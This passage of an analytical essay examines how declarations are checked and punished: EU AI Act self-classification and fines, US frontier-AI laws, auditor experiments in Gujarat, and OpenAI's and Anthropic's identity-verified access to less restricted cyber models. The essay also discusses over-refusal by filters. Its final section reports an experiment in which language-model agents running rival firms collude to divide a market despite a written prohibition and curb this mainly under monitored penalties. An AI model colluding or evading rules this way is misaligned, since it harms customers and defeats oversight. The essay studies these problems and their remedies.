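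Rejecting documents automatically would hurt some honest filers. Decisions may be too recent or obscure for the database, and people mistype page numbers. If each filing has 20 citations and the software wrongly flags one citation in 1,000, it will reject about 2% of accurate filings. Some of those filers could miss a deadline and lose their case.

Checking only that cited cases exist would also miss the errors now becoming common. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), a Florida appeals court found at least 31 places in an amended brief where the lawyer had cited or quoted real cases for things they do not contain. Those cases would all have passed the check, and so would the decisions that Renfer misquoted, although software that searched their text for his quotations should have flagged several. Deciding whether a real case supports an argument takes legal judgment,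 and lawyers who trust the automatic check might read even less carefully.

A warning would avoid most of the harm of a rejection. The filing system could list the citations and quotations it cannot verify, ask the signer to correct or confirm each one, then accept the document either way and keep a record of the answers. This would take an honest filer with an obscure case a minute, and it would show a careless filer, before signing, that b is not zero. Anyone who then confirmed an invented case could hardly claim to have overlooked it, and the court would have a dated record of the false statement.

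## Companies' declarations under the EU AI Act and US state laws

A company's claim about its own AI product is harder to check than a court citation, because most of the evidence is in the company's code, test results and internal documents. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, still relies on such claims for most of the products it regulates, and lets authorities inspect companies without warning. It requires an outside body to approve a few products before they can be sold, which is a form of blocking. Laws in California, New York and Illinois are narrower and apply to the developers of the most powerful models.

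### A hiring tool declared not high-risk

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A system normally counts as high-risk if it is built for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system, among other things.

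There is an exception, and the provider makes the initial decision about whether it applies. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, part of an online edition of the Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights and does at least one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for a later assessment. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, which roughly means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their performance at work.

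Suppose a company sells software that copies details from CVs into a standard form for recruiters. The company can reasonably call this a narrow procedural task. If the software also ranks the candidates by predicted performance, it is almost certainly profiling them, and the exception no longer applies. The same brochure could describe both products, so a company that sells the second could describe it as the first.

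Before the sale, the provider must write down why it considers the system not high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, it must also register itself and the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the short public entry consists of contact details, the product's name and intended purpose, the condition the provider relies on and whether the product is still on sale. The written assessment is longer, and the provider has to show it only to national authorities that ask for it.

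The original Act also required the public part to include a short summary of the provider's reasons and a list of the countries where the system was on the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, deleted both requirements to reduce costs. It kept the registration duty, which the Commission had proposed to abolish, describing it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

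The change appears to save providers little work, since they still have to write the full assessment, and it removes the part of the entry that outsiders could most easily test. A customer could disprove in an afternoon a statement that the software never ranks anyone, but would find it hard to contradict the claim that it performs a "narrow procedural task".

A rejected applicant has more reason than a customer to challenge the entry, but may never hear of the tool. The Act requires employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them, but this duty does not apply if the provider has declared the system not high-risk, even if that declaration is false.

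### What happens if the declaration is false

The European Commission's *Article 80* describes how a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, can reopen the classification. The authority needs "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk, and it may search the database for suspicious entries. If its evaluation finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

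A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it on time therefore pays no fine under this article. That seems fair, because the four conditions are vague. The Commission's guidelines on applying them were due in February 2026, but *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes them as still in draft in July.

But a dishonest provider can claim to have made the same mistake. Suppose a false classification saves €1 million a year and the authority discovers it after two years. If the authority cannot prove intent, the provider keeps the €2 million and starts to comply. The sanction S is then zero, so lying is profitable however often the authority audits. The written assessment helps the authority most here, because the provider had to give its reasons in advance. If its engineers were discussing the ranking feature by email in the month of the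 assessment, a claim of honest error is hard to believe.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), another law firm's guide, lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking most of the Act's duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The higher figure applies in each case. Deliberate misclassification presumably belongs in the first category, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for it, and up to €20 million for misleading an authority.

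The Omnibus reduced these maximums for "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. Their maximum is now the lower figure, as it already was for smaller firms. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine fell from €15 million to €3 million for breaking the main duties, and from €7.5 million to €1 million for misleading information.

The fine for misleading information applies to a company's replies to an authority's requests, not to its database entry. The Act thus treats the reply as a separate declaration, much as courts treat a lawyer's explanation separately from the brief. The Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also covers voluntary replies to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act. A company may decline a simple request for information, but if it answers, the answer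 must be correct. Proving that a reply was wrong should be easier than proving why a company chose a classification two years earlier.

### When approval comes first

A provider that classifies its hiring tool as high-risk doesn't need outside approval. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns most of the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, to internal control. The provider checks its own quality system and documentation and signs a declaration of conformity. It then registers the product with a copy of that declaration, the instructions for use and a basic description of the product's data and logic. Calling the tool "not high-risk" therefore avoids a good deal of work and a much more detailed declaration, but makes no difference to whether an outsider checks the tool.

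Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, are the main exception among the listed uses. Unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards, a notified body must assess the system before sale. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that member states have authorised to assess products. *Annex VII* of the AI Act requires them to examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and to keep monitoring the quality system afterwards.

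The Act also makes some providers block outputs. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council mention refusal training and output controls among the possible safeguards.

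### An inspector who makes appointments

Prior approval can also fail, because a company can deceive the body that approves it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

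The court held that a notified body had no general duty at the time to make unannounced visits, though it had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years, at times the manufacturer cannot predict. Even at this low rate, unannounced audits make concealment harder, because a manufacturer that does not know the date has to keep the evidence hidden every working day, whereas PIP had to clear its factory only eight times in ten years.

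Authorities' power to inspect AI systems without warning comes from Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. Article 14(4)(d) (EUR-Lex) requires member states to give their authorities "the power to carry out unannounced on-site inspections". Authorities must also be able to enter business premises, demand technical documents, and obtain samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act's *Article 74.5*, as copied on the compliance website myctrl.tools, adds that authorities may inspect and take samples remotely.

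The power to inspect under a false identity may be the most useful of these powers for checking a hiring tool. An inspector could subscribe as a small employer, upload fifty invented CVs that differ only in work experience, and see whether the software ranks them. This would reveal a ranking feature however the provider had described it, and the provider could not tell the inspector from a customer. A visit to the office might reveal less, because software is easier to hide than physical materials such as silicone.

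The regulation requires authorities to choose their checks by risk rather than at random, considering possible hazards, a company's past record and complaints, among other factors. A provider with no record and no complaints will probably go a long time without an inspection, and applicants who never hear of a tool will not complain about it. Member states may also require a court's approval before an authority uses its powers. The AI Act sets no minimum number of unannounced inspections, unlike the rules for medical devices.

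Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is generally the sole enforcer if the same company built both the hiring tool and the general-purpose model it runs on. If the tool runs on another company's model, a national authority is usually responsible. During an inspection, the AI Office may copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It must notify the national authority beforehand, but the text doesn't require it to inform the provider until the inspection takes place. A company that refuses to submit can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal, or about €274,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion.

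The Omnibus sends the fines to the EU budget but lets the AI Office reclaim its costs from companies found in breach. In the inspection game, this should slightly reduce lying. With the earlier numbers, in which an audit costs 10 and a caught lie is worth 50 to the auditor, 20% of declarations were false. If the auditor recovers the 10 whenever it finds a lie, the equilibrium condition becomes

50q − 10(1 − q) = 0,

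so the share of lies, q, falls to about 17%. The improvement is modest because the auditor still pays for every check that finds nothing.

The AI Office must also publish its decisions and name the companies involved. This seems to include decisions that close a case without finding a breach. Publishing those is useful because companies may take a long silence as a sign that nobody has the capacity to check.

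### Powers that exist mostly on paper

No authority has yet been able to use Article 80 against a hiring tool. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts and toys, that other EU safety laws cover. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement also covers the classification rules in Article 6, so a provider cannot yet break them.

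The registration article is in a different part of the Act and kept its original date. But it applies to providers that have concluded under Article 6(3) that a system is not high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027 either.

National authorities have had the inspection powers in Regulation 2019/1020 since 2021 and can use them on products such as toys and electrical goods. The AI Office received its own powers to inspect and fine providers of AI systems only in July 2026. Its record is therefore too short to judge, and nobody can estimate from past cases how likely a false classification is to be detected.

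Some providers will be able to avoid the declaration lawfully. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before they apply, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, one unit sold before the rules apply exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without classifying it. Most software changes every few weeks, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which changes authorities consider significant.

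### What frontier developers promise

The US state laws require a different kind of declaration, in which developers explain how they handle the dangers of their most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

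SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

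SB 53 turns a company's safety promises into declarations with legal consequences, but the company writes those promises itself. If it commits to "appropriate testing", hardly anything it does could prove the statement false, whereas the attorney general can check the claims of a company that names its tests and thresholds. SB 53 may therefore encourage companies to write vague frameworks. ICML avoided this problem because the organisers wrote the pledge and the reviewers only chose whether to accept it.

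New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also penalises large developers for false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Neither law requires an outsider to check what a developer has published. An official may find a false statement while investigating an incident, or an employee may report it. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation for doing so. Employees who run the safety tests know the results, so they are the nearest equivalent to an employer who reports a worker's wages to the tax authority. But they may own shares in the company, which would give them a reason to keep quiet.

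Illinois's SB 315 provides the missing check on companies' declarations by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Developers will know to expect a yearly audit, so its value depends partly on whether the auditor can examine records from the whole year instead of those prepared for the visit.

The EU can fine the same companies much more. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. These include giving misleading answers to its requests. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

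### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside auditor's independence depends on how it is chosen and paid. A provider of biometric systems can usually choose among the EU's notified bodies, and a body known for finding faults might lose customers. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this conflict of interest can be and how to reduce it.

Gujarat requires polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year, and each factory normally hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, that changed this for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 473 factories. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers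 repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' reports. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the normal system, the auditors' reports were largely false. Auditors reported only about 7% of factories as above the legal limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% were above it. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution compared with the others, which is direct evidence that more truthful audits change how audited companies behave.

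The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also concerned readings that a second engineer could repeat at the same chimney, whereas two auditors of an AI developer might honestly disagree about what counts as an adequate safety test.

A second experiment in Gujarat suggests caution about inspecting the companies themselves at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that when the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of some factories and chose the extra visits at random, compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself, and the paper estimates that a targeted inspection reduced pollution about three times as much as a random one. This supports the EU's preference for risk-based checks, but only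 where the regulator already has good information about the worst offenders. Gujarat's inspectors had years of experience with their factories, whereas an authority that starts work on hiring software in December 2027 will have a database of very short entries.

The Omnibus adopts part of the Gujarat arrangement. Where the AI Office is responsible for a system that needs outside approval, the Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the task for doing it badly. But the provider still pays the notified body directly, and the Omnibus does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the assessments. Random repeats would be cheap, since the same few notified bodies are likely to assess many products and would risk their reputations on each one.

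### Whether the stakes are high enough

Critics of these laws object that the fines are small for large companies and that regulators lack the staff to find violations. The strength of each objection differs between Europe and California.

For the company with a turnover of €2 billion that saves €2 million by misclassifying its hiring tool, the maximum fine of €60 million is thirty times the gain. A detection probability of one in thirty would therefore be enough to deter a provider that weighs the expected fine against the gain. But if authorities examine 2% of registered tools, recognise half of the false entries they examine and can prove intent in a fifth of those cases, the chance of a fine is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002, and the expected fine is at most €120,000. Authorities would do more good by hiring inspectors or learning to prove intent than by asking for a higher maximum fine.

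California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation may be too low. If a false statement about safety tests let a developer release a model a month earlier and gain $50 million, that penalty would not deter the developer even if discovery were certain. The attorney general could perhaps count several statements as separate violations, but would need more than fifty for the penalties to exceed the gain.

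The Omnibus calls for the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. It makes this subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any money.

Defenders can reply that European authorities can also restrict a product's sale or order its withdrawal, which can hurt a company more than a fine. For a tool that earns €50 million a year, six months off the market would cost €25 million in revenue, and some customers would not come back. This threat also applies to foreign companies with no property in Europe to seize. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act covers them if they sell there.

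If a provider has falsely classified its system, however, Article 80 normally gives it a chance to correct the problem before an authority withdraws the product. The threat of withdrawal therefore gives a company more reason to comply after it is caught than to be honest beforehand. The threat works better on a company that has done none of the required work, because writing the documentation and testing the system could take longer than the deadline for correcting the problem allows.

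Another weakness of fines is that shareholders pay for a manager's decision. Personal liability would avoid this. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. The AI laws do not go as far. SB 53 provides for civil penalties against the developer, and the fines in the AI Act fall on companies and other operators, though member states may add other penalties, including criminal ones. Prison would no doubt frighten an executive more than a fine on the company, but fraud was already a crime in France when PIP was hiding its silicone, and Mas had good reason to think that the certifier would not find it.

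## Stated purpose and verified identity for dual-use AI requests

AI developers must now make declarations to governments, and they also collect declarations from some of their own users. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse many computer-security requests from ordinary accounts but answer them for people who have described their work and proved who they are. The companies monitor how approved users use the models and can withdraw their access.

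The companies want to know about the person because they often can't tell from the text of a dual-use request whether to answer it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Either a vaccine researcher or a weapon maker might ask it. A filter can look for clues in the rest of the conversation, but the user wrote that too. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide to refusal policies from the security company Irregular, likewise gives little weight to a purpose the user merely states.

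### How many honest people a filter refuses

Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. The filter then refuses 9,999 legitimate requests. Even if it also blocks all 100 malicious ones, about 99% of the requests it refuses are legitimate.

A better filter reduces this ratio, but it remains high. Wybitul cites a false refusal rate of around 0.5% for Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system from 2025, which would still mean 50 honest requests refused for each malicious one. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the security filters introduced with that model produce 60% fewer false positives than earlier ones, which would cut the ratio in the example from 100 to 40. But part of the improvement came from a rule change, because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not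 write code to exploit them.

Whether blocking is justified depends on the harm it prevents as well as the ratio. If each refusal costs an honest user $20 in lost time, 100 refusals cost $2,000, and blocking is worthwhile if the average malicious request would do more harm than that. Help with breaking into a hospital's network could easily do more, but help with a technique from an undergraduate course probably would not, because an attacker could look it up. Irregular therefore recommends asking for verification only above some level of technical difficulty. Experts who need the harder material mostly work for known organisations, so they can also prove their identity more easily than students can.

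### Matching credentials to risk

Wybitul proposes that a provider sort sensitive outputs into categories by subject and risk, and decide which credential each requires. In an example from biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, CRISPR gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

When a user asks a question, the model starts to answer and a classifier assigns the answer to a category. The system then checks whether the user holds the credential required for that category. If so, it releases the answer. Otherwise, it refuses and tells the user which credential is missing. When the classification is uncertain, the system can log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before releasing it.

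Wybitul argues that asking for credentials cannot leave honest users worse off if the provider asks only where it would otherwise have refused, because they can still accept the refusal instead of getting verified. In the example above, if the senders of 80% of the wrongly refused requests got verified, the number of wrongful refusals would fall from about 10,000 to 2,000. The effect on safety depends on how many malicious users also pass. Wybitul thinks providers can make the checks strict enough to deter "the overwhelming majority of adversaries", but the proposal is theoretical and includes no test of this.

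A provider could also require credentials for answers that it now gives to everyone. This would inconvenience honest users, though Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to Anthropic's models. But the burden would be heavy for a few people, such as a virologist who might face the check several times a day.

An identity check costs less than $2 per user. In Wybitul's scheme, the check is mainly meant to leave a trail for investigators and discourage misuse, so the middle category relies on the threat of a later check. The top category relies more on the certificate, but a biosafety certificate is evidence that someone can handle dangerous material responsibly and gives little indication of why they want a particular answer. Some countries have no equivalent certificate, so Wybitul suggests that providers manually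 approve researchers there. Linking names to questions also creates a record that somebody could leak or use for surveillance.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI asks organisations to describe themselves and the security work they want to do. Under the participant terms attached to its enterprise application form, the applicant warrants that these answers are "true and correct in all respects" and must report any material change. A false answer is a material breach of the contract. OpenAI can later check some of these answers, for example by asking a company for evidence that the security team it described exists.

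The company also checks identity before it grants access. Individuals must pass a government ID check and sign in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* states that the identity-verification company Persona checks the business, and OpenAI then does its own review.

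Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. For each request, they only have to turn on a setting called Daybreak, which is also the name of OpenAI's security products, and don't have to give a reason. Hospital staff who "break the glass" to open a restricted patient record do have to enter a reason, even if it is uninformative.

OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls but leaves data retention to separate agreements. Some customers have "zero data retention", meaning the provider does not store their requests and answers. According to HKU SPACE's *Accelerate cyber defense with OpenAI and AWS* (2026), apparently a copy of an Amazon announcement, when customers use the models through Amazon's cloud, Amazon keeps requests flagged by an automated classifier for up to 30 days and processes them by software, though customers can ask it to keep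 nothing. If a victim discovers a break-in six months later, the flagged requests will already have been deleted and can't help the investigator.

The terms let OpenAI demand further documents from approved customers, but they set no minimum number of checks and do not mention random ones. If OpenAI finds a problem, it can suspend or end access without a refund and take legal action. The customer must also cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties because of prohibited use of the customer's credentials, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. This could be a much more serious threat to a large security firm than losing its account, because the amount owed grows with the harm, but it means little to a shell company with no assets.

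OpenAI applies stricter rules to GPT-6 Astra, whose release it delayed after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The programme has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for general defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced security testing. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed these rules for three of its models:

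| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval for this model |

Individuals cannot apply for Red, so an independent researcher normally gets the same refusals from Astra as everyone else. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users. With the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue does not reduce refusals even in an organisation approved for Red, so the user has to turn on Red for the request.

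Red approval unlocks far more than Blue approval for requests about advanced attack techniques. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often its models answer such requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model, answered 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can reach, answered 95.0%. Blue approval makes almost no difference here because it removes only the filters around the model, and the model itself still refuses.

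### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme originally had a single level of access. Anthropic lifted its default blocks on activities such as basic penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) for one customer in *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email that the recipient made public. The approval covered only the uses described in the application. Anthropic could therefore compare the customer's later activity with the stated purpose, and it reserved the right to revoke the approval if the activity went beyond those uses.

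In October Anthropic introduced three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. Every applicant has to verify their identity and describe their work.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids |
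| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Further requirements | Organisations attest to basic security controls | Stricter controls, background checks and proof of relevant work | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

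For Red Team Access, Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without relying on the applicant, such as an entry in a public registry of accredited testers. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. As with Danish wages, a second source makes a false statement much riskier. A small testing firm without such an entry can instead show, among other things, that it employs two certified testers and has a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. Such a document is similar to the contract that the tester in the web-server example had to produce, but it covers a past job, so the firm could still misuse the model on the next one.

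Approved users must let Anthropic retain their data, though organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally without retention. By default, people at Anthropic review the flags that its automated systems raise. Amazon's cloud service does not yet support such reviews, so most of its customers cannot join the programme through it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't mention random checks in its description of the programme.

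Penalties under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* range from a warning to termination of access. The policy prohibits users from misrepresenting professional credentials or using another account to return after a ban. Anthropic can also remove a firm from the programme for using it to serve the firm's own clients without separate approval.

The security blogger Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme to banks' checks on their customers. A bank verifies who opens an account, learns what that customer's normal activity looks like, and watches high-risk customers more closely. The comparison fits the identity check better than the monitoring. A penetration tester's normal activity looks like an attack, and the log of requests doesn't show whether the target's owner agreed to the test, so a reviewer has to get that evidence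 from the tester or the client.

Programmes for biology are at an earlier stage. Anthropic's policy names a Life Sciences Verification Program. In September the company said it had developed a programme with the US government for access to the advanced biology capabilities of its model Mythos 5.1, but scientists could not yet enrol.

### No figures on refusals or lies

Neither company appears to have published how many people applied, how many it turned away or how many it later removed for misuse. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the aim of expanding to "thousands" of verified individuals and "hundreds" of teams. Anthropic attributes its slow Red Team reviews to high demand but gives no number.

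OpenAI has disclosed one group of removals, which resulted from a fault in its verification process and were not punishments. It withdrew Blue access from some individuals and asked them to apply again. It apologised but did not say how many people were affected or whether any had given false information. Without such figures, outsiders cannot estimate how likely the companies are to detect a false declaration, or tell whether the threat of losing access changes behaviour.

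### From the output to the person

These programmes screen the person instead of the output, and later checks apply only to approved users. In the earlier example of a million requests, suppose that approved users send 80% of the honest requests that the filter used to refuse, but also 3 of the 100 malicious ones. The filter still blocks the other 97, leaving only 3 for deterrence to deal with. Blocking therefore still provides most of the protection, while the approvals spare about 8,000 honest requests from refusal.

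Knowing who its users are can also let a provider obey a rule about some of them without blocking everyone. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to give access only to US citizens, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the government allowed a limited set of vetted users back into Mythos 5, and four days after that it lifted the order.

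Verification also makes later penalties more effective, because the people who pass it tend to have something to lose. An accredited testing firm that misuses a model risks losing its accreditation and clients, and police would know whom to look for.

Anthropic could add random checks cheaply. It already requires in-house teams that apply for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It could pick one test in fifty at random, ask for the written approval and call the person who signed it. A team that ran five unauthorised tests in a year would then have about a 10% chance of being caught (1 − 0.98⁵), assuming a check always exposes an unauthorised test. To deter the team, the loss from being caught would have to be about ten times the gain from those tests, which is plausible for a firm that depends on its reputation. Clients may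 object to having their names passed to an AI company, but firms could ask for their consent in testing contracts.

### Defenders who cannot wait, and attackers who cannot be punished

Critics of refusals argue that blocking mostly hurts defenders of computer systems. Axios reported in August 2026 that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said that in less than a day the model had completed tasks that earlier models had failed at for weeks. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, and the improvement may be due as much to the model's greater capability as to fewer refusals. Still, a tool that refuses to examine an attack is less useful to someone trying to stop one.

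The conflict is worse when a flaw has just been published. Irregular suggests that a provider might refuse to write code that exploits a new flaw, but allow it for older flaws that most systems have already patched. The danger is greatest in the first days after publication, but that is also when defenders most need to find out whether their own systems are vulnerable. A company that applies for Red Team Access on the day of the announcement may wait more than two weeks for an answer. Neither programme describes emergency access for a defender with an urgent need.

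Some honest users cannot get approved. Independent researchers are ineligible for the higher tiers at both companies, however skilled they are, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Both companies also warn approved users that they may still be blocked by mistake.

Defenders of blocking can reply that the most dangerous applicants are the hardest to punish. A criminal with a false identity loses only that identity, and a government's hackers may be out of reach of any court. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse. An attacker might also take over an honest user's account, and the penalty would then fall on the wrong person. OpenAI's enterprise terms make the customer responsible for all activity through its approved credentials, which gives firms a strong reason to guard their accounts but does not deter the thief. OpenAI and Anthropic have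 both tightened account security accordingly. OpenAI requires security keys for individuals. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic no longer accepts long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, even for Defense Access.

The other argument for blocking is that some harm cannot be undone. A company can restore data from a backup after many kinds of attack, but nobody can recall a spreading pathogen, and punishing the person who lied to get help with it would not protect people already infected. Both companies require more proof for access when a lie could do more damage, and Anthropic prohibits some activities, including extortion and mass data destruction, in every tier.

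## AI agents under audit and penalty

OpenAI and Anthropic penalise people and firms, who have accounts and reputations to lose. But an AI agent can break a rule or misreport its work without its user knowing. If the prospect of an audit made the agent itself behave better, its user would have less to check. Three experiments from 2026 put language models under some mixture of rules, checks and penalties. An incident that July showed the behaviour of about 1,200 agents while a system was recording them.

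### Two firms that divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms run by language models sell the same two products. In every round, each firm chooses how much of each product to make. Prices fall as the firms' total output rises.

The firms can earn more by dividing the market. Suppose, as in the earlier study this experiment replicated, that each firm makes one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and that each firm's cheaper product is the other firm's more expensive one. A product's price is 100 minus half the number of units on sale. If each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it earns 1,800 and customers pay 70 a unit instead of about 63. The firms can divide the market this way without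 communicating, because each can see what the other made in earlier rounds.

The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with itself and with the other two. Each of the six pairings played 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition. In one condition, the firms had no rule against collusion. In another, every prompt included a ban on collusion and a warning that someone might monitor the firms' decisions.

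In the third condition, a program checked the public output figures every round for signs of collusion and moved offending firms up a published scale of penalties. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit (at least $200), and finally a suspension during which it could produce nothing. Firms that spread their production again could gradually return to good standing.

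The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialised and dominated their products than independent competitors would have.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Collusion was lower with penalties in all six pairings. The prohibition had no consistent effect. When GPT-5 Mini played itself, the mean grade was higher with the prohibition (3.60) than without it (2.93).

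These results fit the deterrence condition. In the example, dividing the market gains each firm 356 a round. The lowest fine is 35% of 1,800, or 630, so it deters a calculating firm if the chance of being fined is at least 57%. At the highest rate, a 20% chance is enough. The program checked every round, so it could plausibly reach these probabilities.

### Fear of a fine, or good advice

The threat of sanctions alone seldom kept the firms from colluding. In 81 of the 90 runs, at least one firm received a sanction, and across all runs there were 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come after the program caught someone, as it did at a hospital that emailed employees the same night they opened a record without permission.

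The notices may also have worked as instructions. Each round they listed a firm's current status and any penalty, and included advice to "diversify across commodities". The written prohibition provided no such feedback. The experiment had no condition with the same notices but no fines, which would have shown how much the money mattered. The models also kept notes from round to round, so they could learn that a fine had followed a certain choice, which an agent that starts each task afresh could not do.

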